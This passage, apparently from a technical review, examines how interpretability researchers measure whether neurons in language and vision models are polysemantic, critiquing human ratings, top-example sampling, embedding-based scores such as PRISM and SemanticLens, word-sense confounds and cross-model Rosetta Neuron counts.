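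Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about the metric. Top examples only show whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that a neuron that passed this test would tend to have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations, as SoLU models are. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the extra normalisation can scale it up again, so later layers can still use it. The raters saw the activations before that normalisation, when the feature was faint. The 25-point gain may therefore partly reflect meanings that were still present but too weak for the raters to notice.

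This criticism weakens the comparison between SoLU and ordinary models more than it weakens the 35% figure itself. But 35% is the share of neurons for which someone quickly found a plausible theory, so we can't subtract it from 100% to get the share that are polysemantic. Some of the other 65% may have a single meaning that is hard to recognise, and some of the 35% may have other meanings when they activate more weakly.

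*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. One author judged 50 neurons sampled from a middle layer, using the ten top texts for each. Six neurons responded to surface patterns such as a particular word and eight to broader concepts, for a total of 14, or 28%. The other 36 showed no clear pattern.

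The same annotator judged 50 latents from a sparse autoencoder and found 15 interpretable. Training pushes each latent towards having one meaning, so if the test measured polysemanticity, the annotator should have found a much larger share of latents than of raw neurons interpretable. Either the latents were about as polysemantic as the neurons, or ten texts and one reader are not enough to recognise a single meaning. The annotator was not told where each item came from but may have been able to guess, because in a separate task an annotator identified raw neurons correctly 86% of the time from the size and variability of their activations.

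### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose that a neuron has a second meaning that accounts for 5% of its strong activations. If 20 examples are a random sample of these, the chance that none of them shows the second meaning is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The number of examples differed between the studies:

| Study | Examples per neuron | Chance that none shows the 5% meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, text | 10 | 60% |
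| Elhage and colleagues, text | about 20 | 36% |
| Geva and colleagues, text | 25 | 28% |
| *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, images | 60 | 5% |

Someone who sees a second meaning may still have to ignore it. Suppose that meaning accounts for 5% of a neuron's firings. Under the 80% rule, with one firing per snippet, it would have to appear in at least five of 20 snippets to change the verdict, which would happen about 0.3% of the time. Geva and colleagues required three examples out of 25, which the same meaning would reach about 13% of the time. Both rules are reasonable protection against noise, but neither study could reliably detect a meaning this rare.

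The calculation is also optimistic, because the top examples are a neuron's very strongest activations rather than a random sample of its strong ones. If a neuron fires at 10 for one feature and never above 5 for another, the second feature won't appear among the top 20, or among the top 2,000 if the first feature is common enough. The toy networks with one large weight and several small ones per neuron behave like this. Elhage and colleagues note that language models seem to as well, with many neurons that look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower ones.

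A neuron's top examples can be misleading about what it responds to. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that respond to a two-word phrase such as "prime factors" but not to either word in other pairs. For the 21 phrases they tried, they found many neurons that were almost perfect detectors on the test data. When they ran these neurons on much more text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in a small language model, with 70 million parameters, fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many others.

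In 16 of its top 20 examples from a sample of 10 billion tokens, however, this neuron fired inside German words that begin with "Schönhe". That is exactly 80%, so a rater following the SoLU instructions, the standard test, could have marked the neuron as interpretable, even though it is among the clearest known cases of polysemanticity in a language model.

The obvious remedy is to look at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, as Bricken and colleagues did in later work. Researchers who study image networks can also generate varied images that excite the same neuron, as with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. That method relies on small adjustments to pixels, and it can't be applied to text without changes because one word can't be gradually adjusted into another.

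### Early and late layers

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also offers some of the best evidence on where polysemantic neurons are in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise a property of the text from at most k of a layer's neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the neuron that best indicates the property. They did this for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

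In early layers, the model often needed several neurons to identify a phrase. Three neurons in one layer all fired on "social security", but each also fired on many other things, sometimes more strongly. Those other things differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words.

In the study, some neurons in middle layers seemed to have one meaning, such as "this text is in French" or "this is code in the language Go". The Go neuron responded to the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when the surrounding code was Go. Setting a neuron like this to zero made predictions worse in its own context and hardly changed them elsewhere. In the smallest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average.

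Gurnee and colleagues do not call these neurons monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which may or may not be a second meaning. A very rare second meaning would be nearly impossible to find by sampling, and someone would have to look for it in text where nobody expects French. The study also does not report what share of neurons in any layer are monosemantic, because it started from properties and searched for neurons that matched them.

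Other work on early layers fits what Elhage and colleagues reported about the first MLP layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites Voita and colleagues (2023), who found that most early neurons detect sets of short word sequences, and that the majority fire on many of them. Gurnee and colleagues add indirect evidence that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. Neurons there tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as a model of superposition predicts.

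The two kinds of network therefore seem to show opposite trends. In InceptionV1, early neurons are clean and mixing increases with depth, while in language models the early neurons are the most mixed and the middle layers contain cleaner ones. Comparing early layers would make language models look far more polysemantic, but comparing an image network's late layers with a language model's middle layers could show a much smaller difference, or even the reverse.

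The layers of a language model have no obvious match in a vision model. The early layers of InceptionV1 combine pixels into edges and curves. A language model starts from tokens, which are already words or large parts of words, and Elhage and colleagues found that its early neurons often join them into longer words and phrases. The language model's last layers turn concepts back into tokens. One neuron there fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers". An image classifier doesn't have to turn its concepts back into pixels, so its last layers have no equivalent function.

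The evidence for the trend in language models isn't uniform either. In the SoLU experiment, the ordinary one-layer model scored about 35%, like most of the deeper models, even though all of its neurons are in a first MLP layer. That layer may behave differently when no others follow it, or the raters may have mostly seen strong activations, which hid the polysemanticity. Geva and colleagues found recognisable patterns in every layer they sampled, including the first.

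### Comparing the counts

None of these counts can be compared between vision and language models. For example, Olah estimated in 2020 that the vision team understood about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons quite well, after thousands of hours of work. Raters accepted 35% of neurons in ordinary language models, but these were neurons for which someone had a plausible idea within two minutes. The slightly higher figure therefore doesn't show that text neurons are easier to interpret.

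The 2014 precision score and the 80% rule are the closest match, since both measure how many of a neuron's top examples fit one theme. A researcher could count the image units with a precision of at least 80% and compare that share with the 35%. However, crowd workers had to name a theme for every unit, while the SoLU raters could decide that there was none. The workers also saw 60 images, which are quicker to take in than the 20 passages the raters had to read. The image network was a CNN, so the architecture would differ as well as the input. Researchers have since run psychophysics experiments with many people on the units of many vision models, but only with images.

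Researchers' unequal progress on the early layers of the two kinds of network is still stronger evidence than any of these percentages. Human ratings would need much tighter controls to detect a smaller difference, because raters on the same project differed by 20 points on the same kind of neuron, and changing the nonlinearity moved the score by 25 points even though the input was always text.

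## Automatic scores for images and for text

Automatic scores avoid one weakness of human ratings, because a program applies the same rule to every neuron and can cover whole layers. Most of them rely on an embedding model, a separate network that turns an image or a text into a vector so that similar inputs get vectors with similar directions. The program then measures the similarity of two inputs by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the inputs that activate a neuron are similar to one another, the neuron probably has one meaning. The results depend heavily on which embedding model the researchers choose, because that choice determines which inputs count as unrelated.

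### Similarity among a neuron's images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), introduced the MonoSemanticity score. It uses a large set of images instead of a fixed number of top examples. The program first rescales a neuron's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations on images n and m, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images, the score is

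MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. This is an average similarity in which a pair counts most when both of its images activate the neuron strongly.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed crowd workers the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority choice agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 100% when the two scores differed by 0.8 or more, but 56.6%, barely better than guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1.

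The researchers tested four vision encoders, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. In the last layer of each, the best raw unit scored 0.01. They then trained sparse autoencoders with no more latents than the layer had units, and the best latents scored between 0.59 and 0.83.

The CLIP units are coordinates of the residual stream or of the model's final output, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. Their score of 0.01 may also reflect how activations are rescaled rather than extreme polysemanticity. Suppose we score a unit on 50,000 images, and the 100 that activate it most all show cats and have a rescaled activation of 1. If the unit is at 0 on all other images, only pairs of those 100 images count, and the score is the average similarity of two cat pictures, perhaps 0.8. If the unit is at 0.5 on all other images, the top examples are the same, but pairs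 of them carry less than 0.002% of the total weight, and the score is practically the average similarity of any two images.

CLIP's raw units seem to be in the second situation. An appendix to the April 2025 version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that their scores averaged 0.0135 in all five layers tested, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less. That figure is probably just the average similarity of two ImageNet photographs, since hundreds of units are unlikely to be so equally polysemantic. A low score can therefore mean that a unit has many meanings or merely that its activation is rarely close to its minimum.

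### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use only a neuron's top examples, cropped to the part of the image that matters to the neuron. Their clarity score is the average similarity over all pairs of these crops. Their polysemanticity score comes from sorting the crops into two clusters and adding up the vectors in each, which gives two totals, V₁ and V₂:

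polysemanticity = 1 − cos(V₁, V₂)

Together, the two scores can distinguish a noisy neuron from one with a second meaning. If a neuron's crops all show dogs against cluttered backgrounds, the crops may not be very similar to one another, which makes clarity low. But both clusters mostly show dogs, so their totals point in similar directions and polysemanticity is low too. If half the crops show dogs and half show boats, the totals point in different directions and polysemanticity is high.

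Dreyer and colleagues compared this score with the answers of crowd workers, who looked at 20 crops and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The correlation was above 0.74, and the score predicted the answers better than clarity did. All the neurons in this test came from ResNets, a family of CNNs.

The table gives the two scores for four CNNs that the researchers trained on a small part of ImageNet. (VGG is an older and simpler CNN design than ResNet.)

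| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1% | 89.6% |
| VGG-13 | 41.8% | 83.3% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5% | 84.7% |

The ResNets are easier to interpret than the VGGs by clarity but worse by polysemanticity, so two scores computed from the same crops with the same embedding model can rank networks in opposite orders. This can happen when neurons have more than one clear meaning. For example, a neuron with two very clear meanings would get a clarity of 45% and a polysemanticity of 92% if its 50 examples formed two equal groups, with a similarity of about 0.85 inside each group and 0.07 between them.

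Among standard networks trained on all of ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found higher clarity in ResNets than in vision transformers. This comparison matters most for separating the effects of architecture and input, but the two were measured differently. The image-cropping method didn't work on ViTs, so the researchers located the relevant part of each image from a coarser map of the activations. If the ViT crops included more background, their clarity scores would be lower even if the neurons were equally clear. The scores are also for the layer just before the classifier, which in a ViT is normally part of the residual stream, not an MLP layer.

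### Comparing a score with chance

None of these scores shows what value to expect from a neuron with no structure at all. Gupta and Kumar built their Polysemanticity Index, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, around that question. For each channel of a CNN, a program collects the 50 image patches that activate it most, embeds them with CLIP and sorts them into two to five clusters. It then computes three numbers:

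- S measures how well separated the clusters are.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- D measures how clearly each cluster can be named. CLIP compares the cluster with 1,602 short texts, and D is the average gap between the best match and the second best.

The program repeats each calculation on randomised data 20 times, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for chance. It converts S into

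Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − μ)/σ))

and treats Q and D in the same way. A value at the level of chance becomes 0.5, and a value far above it approaches 1. The index is the product Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂, so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.125.

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to the last two stages of a ResNet-50. Real channels had a higher index than randomised ones in 98.7% of pairs in the last stage and 94.0% in the stage before. One high-scoring channel responded to column-like structures in 54% of its patches and to foliage in the rest, while a lower-scoring one responded to dog faces in all of its patches. For ten high-scoring channels, they also replaced the patch that activated the channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, and one from the channel's other cluster lowered it.

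The calibration is a good idea, but its use here has problems. To randomise the data for S, Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all the vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the rotated data contain the same clusters as the original. Yet they report that Ŝ alone perfectly separates real channels in the last stage from randomised ones, so either the calculation differed from the description or Ŝ magnifies tiny differences between runs of the clustering program. D doesn't require the clusters to have different names, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would raise it. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated at only about 0.42 with the original, and replacing CLIP's text encoder with another gave values of D that correlated at 0.21 with the original values.

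Even with perfect calibration, the index would measure how confident we can be that clusters exist, not how distinct they are. With more patches, chance results vary less, so σ shrinks and the same clusters get a higher index.

Researchers have not settled on a single score even for images. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) evaluates concept bottleneck models, which convert an image into a list of concepts and then classify it from that list alone. When such a model discovers its own concepts, researchers have typically relied on user studies to find out what each one captures. The benchmark replaces these studies with two polysemanticity scores. One uses a vision-language model as a judge, and the other uses embeddings from a vision model to measure how much the evidence for a concept varies visually. Visual variety doesn't always indicate several meanings, though, since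 a coherent concept such as "toy" could appear in pictures that look nothing alike.

### Several descriptions for one text neuron

Most automatic methods for language models write one description per neuron, which can't reveal a second meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), write five:

1. A program runs a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens. It selects 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation for the neuron.
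2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into five groups.
3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they share.
4. The embedding model turns the five descriptions into vectors e₁ to e₅, and the score is their average similarity:

score = (1/10) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

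The sum runs over the ten pairs of descriptions. Here a *low* score means a more polysemantic neuron. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, scored 0.38, and a person who rated the coherence of its five groups on a scale from 0 to 1 gave it 0.40. In the full comparison, seven people rated eight units, and their ratings broadly agreed with the scores, but eight units are too few to show how well the score works in general.

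Kopf and colleagues tested raw MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and SAE latents in two other models. The polysemanticity scores varied a lot, with no consistent trend from early to late layers. In the human studies, by contrast, early neurons looked the most mixed.

The score's accuracy depends on the quality of the descriptions. To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 unrelated texts. They report the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance. For each model, the table also shows scores for an earlier method that writes one description per neuron.

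| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Earlier method, one description | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The scores in the first row make the method look better than it is, because they use the best of five tries. With ten texts against 1,000, the best of five useless descriptions would score about 0.61 on average. The result for GPT-2 XL is far above that, so at least one description per neuron usually captures something real. For Llama, the average description is hardly better than chance. If a description doesn't predict when the neuron fires, its difference from the other four isn't evidence that the neuron has several meanings.

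PRISM's first step selects excerpts by a neuron's average activation over 512 tokens, so the excerpts may show the neuron's response to topics better than its response to particular words. A strong response to a single token gives a low average, while a weak response to a topic throughout the excerpt gives a higher one. The number of groups is also fixed, so every neuron gets five descriptions, whether it has one meaning or eight.

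### Why the numbers don't compare across modalities

An image neuron's MonoSemanticity score and a text neuron's PRISM score are both average cosine similarities, and both are higher for more monosemantic neurons. But a similarity of 0.4 between two photographs is not comparable to a similarity of 0.4 between two sentences written by Gemini.

Image and text scores would still be hard to compare even if researchers used the same formula for both. Suppose that two unrelated images have an average similarity of 0.5 under the image embedding model, and two unrelated texts have an average similarity of 0.1 under the text embedding model. If an image neuron scores 0.6 and a text neuron scores 0.4, the image neuron looks more monosemantic. But the text neuron is 0.3 above its random baseline, while the image neuron is only 0.1 above. The text neuron also ranks higher as a share of the distance from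 the baseline to 1, at 0.3/0.9 = 33% compared with 0.1/0.5 = 20% for the image neuron.

The baselines of real embedding models differ just as much, even on the same images. The raw CLIP units that averaged 0.0135 were scored with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions. With a smaller version of CLIP as the embedding model, they averaged about 0.48. In CLIP's last layer, the latents of one type of sparse autoencoder averaged 0.16 with DINOv2 and 0.59 with the smaller CLIP. The latents' average was therefore 12 times that of the raw units with DINOv2, but only 23% higher with the smaller CLIP. If we treat the raw averages as baselines and rescale as in the invented example, the latents get 15% and 21%, which are closer but still not equal.

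The effect on SemanticLens's polysemanticity score could be even larger. If every pair among 50 unrelated images has the same similarity s, and the images are divided at random into two groups of 25, the cosine between the two groups' totals is 25s/(1 + 24s). The polysemanticity score is then 0.75 with DINOv2 (s = 0.0135), which would look highly polysemantic, and 0.04 with CLIP (s = 0.48), which would look almost perfectly monosemantic.

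Subtracting a random baseline aligns the bottom of the two scales but not the top. Suppose that, in the invented example, two images of the same thing have an average similarity of 0.9, but two texts about the same thing reach only 0.5. The image neuron's score is then a quarter of the way from its baseline to 0.9, while the text neuron's is three quarters of the way from its baseline to 0.5. A fair comparison needs two reference points in each modality, one for "clearly one meaning" and one for "no meaning at all". Kopf and colleagues took a step towards the lower reference by assigning descriptions to neurons at random, which gave clearly lower similarities than the neurons' own descriptions did. They used this as a check but did not include it in the score.

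Using a single embedding model for both modalities, such as CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space, doesn't guarantee that their similarity scores are on the same scale. Pach and colleagues report that in CLIP's space, an ImageNet picture has an average similarity of 0.283 to its correct class name and 0.185 to a random one. Both are far below the 0.48 that two random pictures seem to have, though the figures may come from different sizes of CLIP.

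The choice of data also affects the scores. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, so a neuron that responds to dogs and to something ImageNet lacks will appear to respond only to dogs. PRISM's web text covers a far wider range of subjects, so a second meaning has more chances to appear. Similarly, BERT's output numbers seemed to change their meaning from one collection of text to another.

Finally, the scores depend on how specific a neuron's meaning is. Pach and colleagues' best latents respond to things as narrow as close-up pictures of koalas. A neuron that responded equally to all animals would also have one meaning, but it would score lower because its images would be less alike. The April version of the paper contains some evidence of this. The researchers trained an autoencoder on pictures of living things, with latents in five nested groups meant to run from general to specific. The average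 score rose from 0.06 in the most general group to 0.24 in the most specific. If language models have more abstract neurons than image classifiers do, they would appear more polysemantic on a similarity score for that reason alone.

Measures that use only a neuron's activations, such as excess kurtosis (how heavy-tailed their distribution is), need no embedding model, but they can't show whether the inputs that activate the neuron are related.

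### Shared words and shared meanings

Text has a further complication, because one word can have unrelated meanings. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. It may only be detecting the word, but a program that clusters whole passages would probably put the two kinds of sentence in different groups, making the neuron look polysemantic. The raters in the SoLU experiment could accept a single word as a neuron's one meaning, so the same neuron could pass a human test and fail an automatic one.

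Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses from a collection of text in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then formed pairs of sentences in a 2×2 design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
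| **Different word** | "bank" (loans) and a synonym, such as "lender" | "bank" (loans) and an unrelated word |

They recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the word's position in each sentence and measured how similar the activations were between the two sentences. They tested nine language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion.

In all nine models, two sentences that used the same word in different senses had more similar activations than two sentences that used different words for the same thing. In the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Comparing which neurons were active, rather than how strongly they fired, gave the same order.

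Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the result as a ratio. Let w be the extra similarity from sharing a word and m the extra similarity from sharing a meaning. If the two effects simply add up, as they approximately did, the ratio is

R = (w − m) / (w + m)

R is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if word and meaning matter equally. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the effect of the word fell from more than six times that of the meaning to just under twice. In the largest model, R averaged 0.45, which makes the word about 2.6 times as important as the meaning.

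The design probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which lowers the measured effect of meaning. Most of the models also process text from left to right. In a sentence such as "The bank was muddy", they reach "bank" before the word that reveals its sense, so at that position they can represent only the word, not its sense. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and its ratio dropped to 0.21, lower than GPT-2's.

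It also isn't clear that the MLP layers add much to the effect. The vectors that represent tokens before the first layer already have ratios between 0.71 and 0.89. The first MLP layer has a higher ratio than these vectors in the left-to-right models that Ait Hou and Hwa checked, but only slightly higher in most of them. The ratio is lower in BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions. In GPT-2, it is below its starting value in every layer after the first. A simple explanation is that the vectors initially represent which word the token is, and gradually come to represent the word's meaning instead.

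Ait Hou and Hwa also examined individual neurons. Without taking a word's sense into account, they identified the neurons in GPT-2 that fired most reliably and specifically for each word. About 67% of these word detectors responded almost equally to both senses, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them. In a separate experiment, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their averages. When the neurons responded more to one sense, this made GPT-2 worse at predicting text with that sense and hardly affected the other. It had little effect on either sense when the neurons didn't distinguish them. The overlap due to words is also concentrated in a few directions. Removing 20 directions from the activations, 1% of the dimensions or fewer, reduced the gap between shared words and shared meanings by 37% to 51%.

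Sparse autoencoders did not remove the effect. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words fired regardless of the word's sense, and a dictionary four times as large gave similar figures. However, such a latent does not necessarily detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example fires for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and on 47.5% of all inputs. That is too often to identify any particular word, although they interpret the latent as representing word form.

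### How much this could inflate scores

For neurons that a standard score marked as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose every input for containing an ambiguous word, so this figure can't be read as the share of measured polysemanticity in language models that is false. When they corrected the score for word detectors, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label. They call this a conservative estimate, since they corrected for only the 50 clearest detectors of each word. On this evidence, word detection accounts for some of the text neurons labelled polysemantic, but not most of them. Its effect should be largest in early layers, where the word matters most and where people have found language models to be most polysemantic.

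Images could have a problem like the one with "bank", with a shared texture or colour in place of the shared word. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that uses one mop-like feature to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a long corded white coat. An embedding model that mainly represents objects would place the dogs far from the mops, so a neuron for this feature would look polysemantic. A person who noticed the cords would say that the neuron detects one texture.

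The inflation is probably smaller for images, though. The two senses of "bank" share only their spelling, so an embedding model built to capture what a passage is about is unlikely to rate them as similar. A mop and a Komondor look alike, especially when the crop shows only the cords, and image embeddings retain a good deal of information about appearance. To test this, researchers could repeat the 2×2 design with pairs of pictures that share a texture, an object, both or neither. They could then check whether a mop and a Komondor produce more similar activations than a Komondor and a beagle do, and whether the image scores count the shared texture as one meaning or two.

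## Studies that apply one method to both language and vision

Comparing image scores with text scores means little when the scores come from different procedures. A few studies apply one procedure to both image and language networks, or examine image and text neurons inside one network. None fairly compares how polysemantic the two kinds of neuron are, but the largest study shows that image and language models change in similar ways as they grow.

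### One logical search for images and sentences

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe what a neuron responds to with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They use inputs that already carry labels for many concepts. A program applies a threshold to the neuron's activations, so that the neuron counts as either on or off for each input. It then looks for the formula that best matches this pattern, as measured by intersection over union:

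IoU = (inputs where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (inputs where at least one of these holds)

The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It combines each of these with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search like this can miss the best formula.

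For one image neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula combining ten concepts reached 0.17. The formula included tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to detect most kinds of sports ground.

Mu and Andreas ran the same search on two networks, but nearly everything else differed:

| | Images | Text |
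|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, a CNN that classifies scenes | A recurrent network, which reads sentences word by word, followed by an MLP |
| Task | Name the type of place | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither |
| Neurons | 512 channels in the last convolutional layer | Neurons in a layer of 1,024 that are on for at least 5% of inputs |
| Concepts | 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours | Common words, parts of speech and the overlap between the two sentences |
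| A neuron is on | In the top 0.5% of its activations | Whenever its activation is above zero |

The average IoU for the image network rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 of its neurons alongside their formulas and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31%) were polysemantic. Longer formulas also fitted the text network's neurons better, and the fit was still improving beyond 30 concepts. However, they don't report a share of polysemantic neurons for text, so the two networks can't be compared on this measure.

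The 31% figure also depends on people seeing the pictures as well as the formulas. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 had formulas that combined apparently unrelated words. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the pictures showed that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Someone who read only the formulas would have counted 68 of the 128 neurons (53%) as polysemantic. The text network could easily have the same problem, since a neuron for any idea that isn't a word or a part of speech would get a formula that looks like an arbitrary list.

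The IoU values aren't comparable either, because the thresholds differ. If a neuron and a formula are independent, and each is on or true for a fraction p of inputs, their IoU is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.0025 at p = 0.005 but 0.43 at p = 0.6. One text neuron had an IoU of 0.586, far above the image average, yet Mu and Andreas labelled it "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of a few words such as "sleeping" and "nobody", which must be true of most sentence pairs.

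The thresholds could also bias a count of meanings. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticise the original method for explaining only a neuron's highest activations. This criticism applies to the image neurons, whose weaker responses fell below the threshold. The text neurons counted as active at any positive activation, so the method was more likely to detect a weak second meaning in them.

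Finally, a good formula seems to indicate something different in each network. The image network was more accurate on inputs that activated its well-explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31), while the text network was less accurate on them (−0.60). Many of the text neurons with good formulas detect crude shortcuts. For example, one fires when the second sentence contains "nobody", a word the network associates with contradiction. The search could find such neurons because its text concepts were mostly single words. The text network is also neither a transformer nor a model that predicts text, so even a fair comparison would provide little evidence about the 2022 claim.

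### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use much larger and more modern networks. They study Rosetta Neurons, whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. To find them in two models, A and B, they follow four steps:

1. They run the same inputs through both models, either about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 images.
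2. They line up the positions. Two language models may divide a text into different tokens, so the comparison uses stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both models. For images, they resample the patches of one model to fit the grid of the other.
3. They calculate the correlation between the activations of every neuron in A and every neuron in B.
4. They keep a pair if each neuron is the other's best match.

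The language models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and have roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The image models have 80 million to 5 billion parameters. All of them are transformers, unlike InceptionV1.

In both modalities, the number of Rosetta Neurons grows with the total number of neurons N roughly as

count = c × N^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The curves fit the data closely, although some of them have only three points. Because α is below 1, larger models have more Rosetta Neurons but a smaller share of them. The most controlled example compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed:

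| Parameters | Neurons | Rosetta Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Dravid and colleagues checked that the matching procedure doesn't create this pattern by itself. Untrained networks had few matches and no clear trend. When the researchers shuffled the positions in one of two trained models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. An exception to the pattern was DINOv3, an image model in which the count did not rise steadily with size, possibly because its training puts extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

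The counts themselves can't be compared between modalities, because the pairs of models differ. The language pairs consist of two models that both predict the next token. Each image pair combines a model that generates images with one that recognises or represents them. Models that do different jobs probably have fewer neurons in common, so a lower count for images wouldn't show that image neurons are more polysemantic. (The generated images themselves seem to matter less. When the researchers matched two recognition models, generated images gave about 93% as many matches as real ones.)

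A Rosetta Neuron also doesn't have to be monosemantic. Two models might learn the same mixture of features, and a neuron with one clear meaning might have no counterpart in the other model. Dravid and colleagues therefore needed to explain why recurring neurons should be more monosemantic, and to measure separately whether they are.

### The allocation model

Their argument treats clean neurons as a limited resource, much as Scherlis and colleagues treated the dimensions of a layer. Suppose that a network has N neurons and more than N features, ranked from most to least important. The importance of the feature at rank r falls as

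wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ. To calculate it, we take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly and divide the variance due to that feature by the variance due to everything else. At s = 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The network then chooses the scores that maximise

Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very noisy feature helps a lot, while further improving an already clean one helps little.

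At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. This means that wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) is the same for all of them. If r₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, the solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it

The sum of these scores grows roughly as r₀^β. The sum is limited to κN, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed isolation threshold grows at the same rate.

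These well-isolated features should be the ones that produce Rosetta Neurons. If a feature has isolation s in both models and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the two neurons have a correlation of s/(1 + s), so a well-isolated feature produces a strong match. Neurons that mix many unimportant features probably mix different ones in each model, which makes them hard to match.

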